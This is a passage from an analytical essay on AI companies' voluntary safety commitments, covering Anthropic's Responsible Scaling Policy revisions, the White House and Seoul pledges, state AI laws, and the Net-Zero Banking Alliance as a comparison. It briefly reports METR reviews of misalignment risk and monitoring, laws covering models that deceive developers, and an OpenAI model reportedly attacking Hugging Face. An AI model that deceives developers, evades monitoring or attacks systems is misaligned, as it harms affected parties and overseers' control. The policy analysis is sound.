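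A footnote in the policy always allowed an exception based on rivals' actions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it. Version 2, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. It no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later.

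Anthropic mostly kept to the policy while the requirements were modest. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports a few lapses from the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, and it responded to that one by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for the first time. But it also eased some requirements before they applied in full:

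- In October 2024 it turned a threshold for models that can act and copy themselves autonomously, which would have triggered stricter safeguards, into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing.
- In May 2025, the month in which ASL-3 came into use, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic gave reasons for changing the autonomy threshold, and its judgement that these capabilities did not need ASL-3 may well have been right. Still, the company both set the threshold and decided whether its own models had met it.

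### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do, but says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
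|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of models by states | Required at a higher capability threshold | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
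| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Stricter safeguards | Work towards published goals, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry |

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly accelerate the work of a large, first-rate research team. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a rival adopts a better one that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant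 effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither duty to delay applies when the race is close and one leading developer is careless. The race model applied to OpenAI gives the highest chance of disaster in that same situation. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it is well ahead.

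Two kinds of document partly replace the pledge. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic grades its own progress and states that the goals are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had achieved two of the goals. One of these was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them work.

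Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

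### The later versions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 replaced the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a capable team. Now it has to substitute for one of the world's few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new definition is clearer, but a model probably has to be more capable to meet it.

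Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the most detailed definition of the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, to two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, the threshold would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

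Version 3.4 also narrowed staff access to the full Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises this to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. This matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. The company also wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations that the policy does not cover, but an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken such a promise.

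### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the first policy had partly succeeded. It had made the company build better safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the pledge could not continue as it was.

One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, so the pledge still worked inside the company. But the ambiguity made it harder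 to persuade others, because a lab that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking governments to act.

Another reason was the political climate, in which governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company also argued that no developer could achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its top security standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This explains why Anthropic could not promise Level 5, but not why Level 4, a lower standard meant to stop theft by states, also became only a recommendation.

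Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at greater length in a post that Williams and Freund discuss. He acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, and he did not expect sufficient regulation. Another argument for version 3.0 is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

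That argument fits conviction narrative theory well, because a pledge that penalizes a company for noticing danger encourages a divided state. Version 3.0 removes the penalty and commits Anthropic to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it goes ahead with them. This keeps the company's doubts in the open but makes them less likely to stop it.

### GovAI's verdict and the critics

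Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the danger from rivals. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something in return. They preferred the last, because honesty about constraints seemed better to them than a promise nobody would keep. They especially welcomed the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

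They also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious, and it might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high and then justifies release will not have the same effect. They feared other companies would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also wanted more promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

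Their preference rests on the belief that Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway. Anyone who thought a pause was a real possibility should see the loss as more serious.

Other critics objected to how Anthropic had presented the pledge. Some say that its staff had described it as binding, and that people trusted the company more as a result. Williams and Freund agree that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company can fairly reply that its exception was public from the first day. But readers had to find a footnote to learn about it, and anyone who relied on what staff said had little reason to look. This criticism also counts against the new promises, because the same company makes and interprets them.

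In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary flexibility and pointed to sacrifices elsewhere, including strong biological safeguards and support for California's AI law. His underlying argument was that the forces that lead other companies to raise their standards are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". This claim that a careful developer should lead has the same weakness as Pichai's argument about underinvestment, because it sets no limit and could justify relaxing any promise that threatened Anthropic's position.

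### Why the pledge fell when it did

Anthropic dropped the pledge while the largest cloud companies were still increasing their capital spending, and before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. This is clear evidence against the prediction that safety commitments last until money runs short.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, over the limits it placed on military use of its models. It did not mention the dispute in its published reasons for version 3.0, which concern a different kind of promise. Political pressure may have made the company more reluctant to be seen slowing down American AI, but there is no direct evidence of this. Amodei later listed the dispute among the things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage. If that is right, the company was willing to lose business to keep its limits on military use in the same month that it gave up its pledge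 to pause. Refusing a customer's terms means losing revenue, whereas a pause could make a lab fall behind its competitors.

The evidence that competition led Anthropic to rewrite its policy is strong, because the company named it as the main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". This may explain why the company rewrote the policy instead of relying on its existing exception for rivals, which depended on what a rival was already doing or about to do. Anthropic was acting on a story about how its rivals would behave later. The story is plausible, and acting early has advantages, but the company had a strong interest in believing it.

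The pledge was also about to become harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The timing fits the prediction that a promise's structure determines whether it lasts, since nobody outside the company could enforce this pledge and Anthropic's board could change it.

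Some evidence also supports a change of story. Anthropic's original plan relied on governments becoming more worried as AI became more capable, but they became more interested in competitiveness instead. The company's belief in the danger does not seem to have weakened, so the change was in what it expected politicians to do. It is impossible to say how much this mattered, because the political turn, the pressure from rivals and the approach of the thresholds happened at the same time, and the only detailed explanation is the company's own public justification. The eleven other companies with similar frameworks could provide a better test. If those furthest from their own thresholds keep their promises longest under the same politics, the cost of keeping the promises would be a better explanation than the political mood.

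### What the Risk Reports have delivered

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, within its own six-month deadline. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document raised the estimated risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are part of ASL-3, the clearest promise retained in version 3.0. The disclosure is evidence that the reports are informative, but it also shows that the company failed to notice the gap for most of a year.

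METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been the main outside reviewer. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first Risk Report that covers automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR updated its review to cover them.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk is low because the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, testing would probably have revealed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and monitoring would probably limit the harm from much of any remaining misalignment. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly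 because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence did.

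An argument that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker with every new model, so this agreement offers little reassurance about the next one. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

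METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version of the August report had put the effect at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version expressed less confidence in this, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

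METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The range extends well to either side of two, so the ambiguity that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping the pledge also affects the new threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

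Version 2.2 would have required stricter safeguards once a threshold of this kind was crossed, or a pause if they were not ready. In the same case, version 3.4 requires outside review of the report if it is heavily redacted, and a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful. The policy did not require the slowdown that Amodei has promised since September 2026.

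## The White House and Seoul commitments after the political turn

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote and rewrote their own policies, but groups of companies also signed identical promises at the request of governments in July 2023 and May 2024. The US administration that took office in January 2025 was much less interested in such promises. Because the signatories had agreed to the same words and faced the same change of administration, comparing them gives some idea of how much a political reversal matters.

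### Two sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies would:

- test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, using both their own staff and outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming)
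- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound
- publish a report on each significant new model
- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies set no deadlines and did not promise to stop anything. Only the model reports had to be public. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

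At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made stricter promises, which are reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

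The Seoul commitments included a pledge to pause, with no exception for a company whose competitors kept going. But each company set its own risk thresholds, could withhold sensitive commercial information, and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. Four more companies had signed by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

### From danger to competitiveness

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, part of a series that Britain had started as the AI Safety Summit. US vice president JD Vance told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation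 in June.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new names as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan that began by calling for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation". In November Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In December he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

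Officials never stopped discussing danger altogether. The Action Plan uses the word "security" 55 times and asks the government to evaluate national security risks in frontier models. Concern grew again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered requiring companies to submit such models for review before release, but its June order made the review voluntary. On 12 June the White House also used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

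The official narrative changed twice in about eighteen months, first because of a change of government and then because of a model's capabilities.

### How well companies kept the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House promises. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

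The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
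| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and they averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the others. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in the second. This difference may partly reflect their businesses, since a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few weights of its own to protect.

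The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that made such models; the rest got the points automatically |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
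| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Applying AI to major problems | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 17% if Palantir gets no points |

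The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks for weight security in their detailed results but no marks in their discussion. Without those points, Palantir's total falls to 37 per cent. They also report 37 per cent for Scale AI in one place and 40 per cent in another. The tables above use the values that match the overall average.

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Except for the model reports, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A point is also weak evidence of good conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with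 child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

All 30 indicators count equally, so publishing a list of improper uses adds as much to a company's score as running a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Weighting the eight promises equally instead lowers the average to 49 per cent. The scores do not show whether a company changed its behaviour because of a promise, since it may already have been doing the same things. OpenAI ranked first even though it closed its Superalignment team during the period covered, because its pledge of computing power was not among the eight promises.

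The study's evidence ends three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so it describes how companies behaved under the government that had asked for the promises. Even then, they had documented only about half of what they had agreed to do. At Britain's 2023 summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access. Both sets of lapses came before the political turn, so it cannot have caused them.

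### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul deadline is easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document does what the Seoul text asked for, though counting both would raise the total to 14. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to deliver, including all three Chinese signatories.

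The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive has nevertheless signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. The institute is a campaigning nonprofit, and it grades nine companies in the index with a panel of outside experts.

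More than half of the published frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days before the Paris summit, after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had probably finished much of the drafting by then, but they chose to publish the documents when they could have quietly dropped them.

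Companies became slower to publish reports on individual models that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI's omission was arguably consistent with the White House promise, which covered only significant new models above a certain level of capability. xAI never signed that promise, though in Seoul it affirmed public reporting as good practice.

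### Kept, weakened or abandoned

The 12 companies that published frameworks kept that promise, but it is harder to say whether they kept the more important promise to stop if they could not control the risk. The Seoul text mentions halting both development and release, so a framework should contain conditions for each. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) finds conditions for halting release in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

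By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that four of those six had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It did not assess G42 or Microsoft. OpenAI kept its promise in form but weakened it by adding a competitor clause to its framework, which still requires a halt at the highest threshold. xAI promised to publish a framework and did so in form only, since Bullock describes the document as cursory and general.

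Anthropic comes closest to having abandoned the Seoul pledge, because it no longer accepts a general duty to pause. It did explain the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, and it could argue that the text allowed its approach to evolve. That reading seems generous, since the text lets a company change how it meets the commitments but not drop one. Mistral and Zhipu have neither kept their promise to publish nor publicly renounced it, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have abandoned it or are very late.

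Vague wording makes many other promises hard to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

The political turn explains these outcomes only in part. Five of the six companies with no framework are based outside the United States, so the political change in Washington is a poor explanation for why they have none. The American companies went through the same change and still published their frameworks, though several later loosened the promise to stop. Publishing a document takes little effort and has a clear deadline, whereas stopping could make a company lose its position. This supports the prediction that a promise's structure and what a company would lose by keeping it matter more than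 the story around it.

The second shift is the best evidence that politics does matter. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government access to their models for testing. After Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements as well. These three companies had known for years that governments wanted such access, and they agreed once the administration was worried enough to press for it. The threat of a law making review compulsory may also have helped persuade them.

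### Which promises became law

State politicians moved in the opposite direction from the White House. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after Trump took office, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws are milder than California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying also weakened SB 53.

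CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were those that mirrored what companies already did. The voluntary promises thus gave legislators a model that the largest companies would find hard to oppose, but they also seem to have limited what legislators could pass.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026.

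| Promise | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required of large developers, who must also follow it | Required of large developers | Required of signatories, who may publish a summary |
| Report on new models | Required | Required | Required, to the regulator |
| Share information about dangers | Serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
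| Outside testing | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used it | Optional, with the same disclosure | Expected, with exceptions |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Only if the company's own framework requires it | No general duty | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |

The duty to follow a published framework is the most important change, because it can turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each describe how they comply with the law in a separate document from the policy that contains their more ambitious promises. Bullock notes in discussing xAI that California has no realistic way to make a thin framework more informative.

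Legally required incident reporting goes further than the voluntary promises did. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. But the legal definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in 2026. That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

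### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European duties also apply. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but New York opened its registration website on 10 November and announced an enforcement unit a week later. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's records law will not give the public a right to see the incident reports.

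Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is only 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and a far smaller share for a frontier lab. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and also requires independent audits. Bullock fears that auditors will compete by being lenient because the developers will pay them.

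No federal statute turns the White House or Seoul promises into law, and federal testing before release remains voluntary. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits nationwide. In exchange, it would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bill would probably override most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted on AI development.

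The state laws also leave several of the original promises voluntary, such as rewarding outsiders who find flaws and researching harm to society. The White House text does not specify whether a state or European law counts as the regulation that would release companies from their promises. A company could argue that SB 53 has replaced its promise to report on new models, but would have a much weaker case for dropping red-teaming by outside experts, because SB 53 does not require such testing.

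California and New York require a lab to stop when it reaches a dangerous threshold only if the lab has written such a rule into the framework it must follow. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that around early December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator proposed a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development. The bill has not become law.

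## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 to 2025

AI companies are still rewriting their promises, so it is too early to know which will last, but banking offers a completed case. In 2021 a group of rival banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to reduce the greenhouse gas emissions they finance. About a hundred others later joined. The largest American banks left within about two months of the 2024 US election, and the alliance closed in October 2025. The remaining question is whether the banks also abandoned their own promises and changed how they lent.

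### What the banks promised

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, run by the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI), began with 43 banks on 21 April 2021, the day before a climate summit hosted by Joe Biden. The story behind the alliance was that governments had committed to a low-carbon economy and that banks could profit by financing the change. In UNEP FI's launch announcement, *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Biden's climate envoy John Kerry called the transition "a vast commercial opportunity as well as a planetary imperative". In this story, as in the belief that a careful developer should lead in AI, a company could do good and pursue its own interest at the same time.

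A bank's emissions come mostly from the companies it lends to. Each member promised to bring these "financed emissions" to net zero by 2050, on a path that would limit global warming to 1.5°C. It had 18 months to set 2030 targets for its most polluting sectors, and 36 months to set targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, steel, and oil and gas. It also had to publish its progress every year.

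UNEP FI's *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021) had gaps. A bank could depart from the guidelines on targets if it explained why. A footnote excluded the bonds and shares that banks help their clients sell, a major source of money for oil and gas companies. The banks also signed "with the expectation that governments will follow through on their own commitments", much as Anthropic's pause pledge relied on governments to act. The alliance could expel a bank that did not report, but *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found no clear penalty for a bank that reported and missed its targets. Campaigners quoted in Axios' *The finance sector links arms on climate* (2021) called the plan inadequate on the day of the launch.

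Membership still grew quickly. It passed 100 banks within ten months and reached 144 in 2024, and the members held over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets. According to UNEP FI's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Update* (2024), 97 per cent of the 122 banks that had reached the first deadline had set targets. About four-fifths of the 50 banks at the second deadline had set the wider range of targets, and nearly two-thirds of the 91 banks due to publish a plan for meeting their targets had done so. Compliance was highest for the easiest task, as it was with the Seoul commitments on AI.

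### How the alliance came apart

Pressure on the alliance began while it was still growing. Energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made oil and gas companies more attractive customers. That year, according to Climate Home, attorneys-general from 19 Republican-led states opened an investigation into leading American banks, some of which were already threatening to leave the alliance over the legal risk. In June 2024 Republicans in the House of Representatives accused financial companies of "decarbonization collusion", alleging that rivals who agree to restrict credit to an industry are breaking antitrust law. Frances Sawyer, a consultant quoted in Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, thought that such cases had no solid legal basis but that the fear of a hearing was enough to deter companies.

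Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had followed by early January, before Trump took office. ESG Dive (2025) reports that Canada's six largest banks had also left by the end of January.

In 2024 members voted to keep the 1.5°C goal and to extend their targets to bonds and shares. On 15 April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules, reversing much of that decision. More than 80 per cent of members voted, and 90 per cent of the votes were in favour, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*.

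| Rule | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on warming | 1.5°C | "Well below" 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| Setting targets | Mandatory, or explain why not | Recommended |
| Bonds and shares sold for clients | In targets from November 2025 | No longer required |

The Dutch bank Triodos left the same day because it considered the new rules too weak, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. Larger banks also left despite the looser rules, with HSBC leaving in July and Barclays and UBS in August. The remaining banks still had combined assets of $41 trillion that month, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and several in northern Europe publicly supported the alliance. The alliance suspended its work on 27 August and closed on 3 October, after its members voted to keep only its guidance.

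People who followed the alliance disagree about why it failed. Truzaar Dordi, a climate finance researcher at the University of York, told Mongabay that Trump's election was a catalyst for a decline that had already begun (*Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses*, 2025). In Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists blame high energy prices and lost business more than politics, and say the alliance never made much business sense.

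Figures in Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking ‘zombie’ net-zero targets* (2025) support the business explanation. The 65 largest banks provided $922 billion of fossil fuel financing in 2021, $707 billion in 2023 and $869 billion in 2024. Most of the rebound must have come before Goldman Sachs left, because it left only a few weeks before the end of 2024. But energy prices cannot explain why six competitors resigned within about a month, just after an election. Most likely, business conditions had made membership less attractive and the election determined when the banks left.

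Share prices suggest that investors had stopped taking membership seriously before the banks left. In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that founding members' shares fell by about 2 per cent on average when they joined, as if investors expected the banks to keep a costly promise. Later signings had no significant effect on share prices, and neither did the departures.

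### Whether membership changed lending

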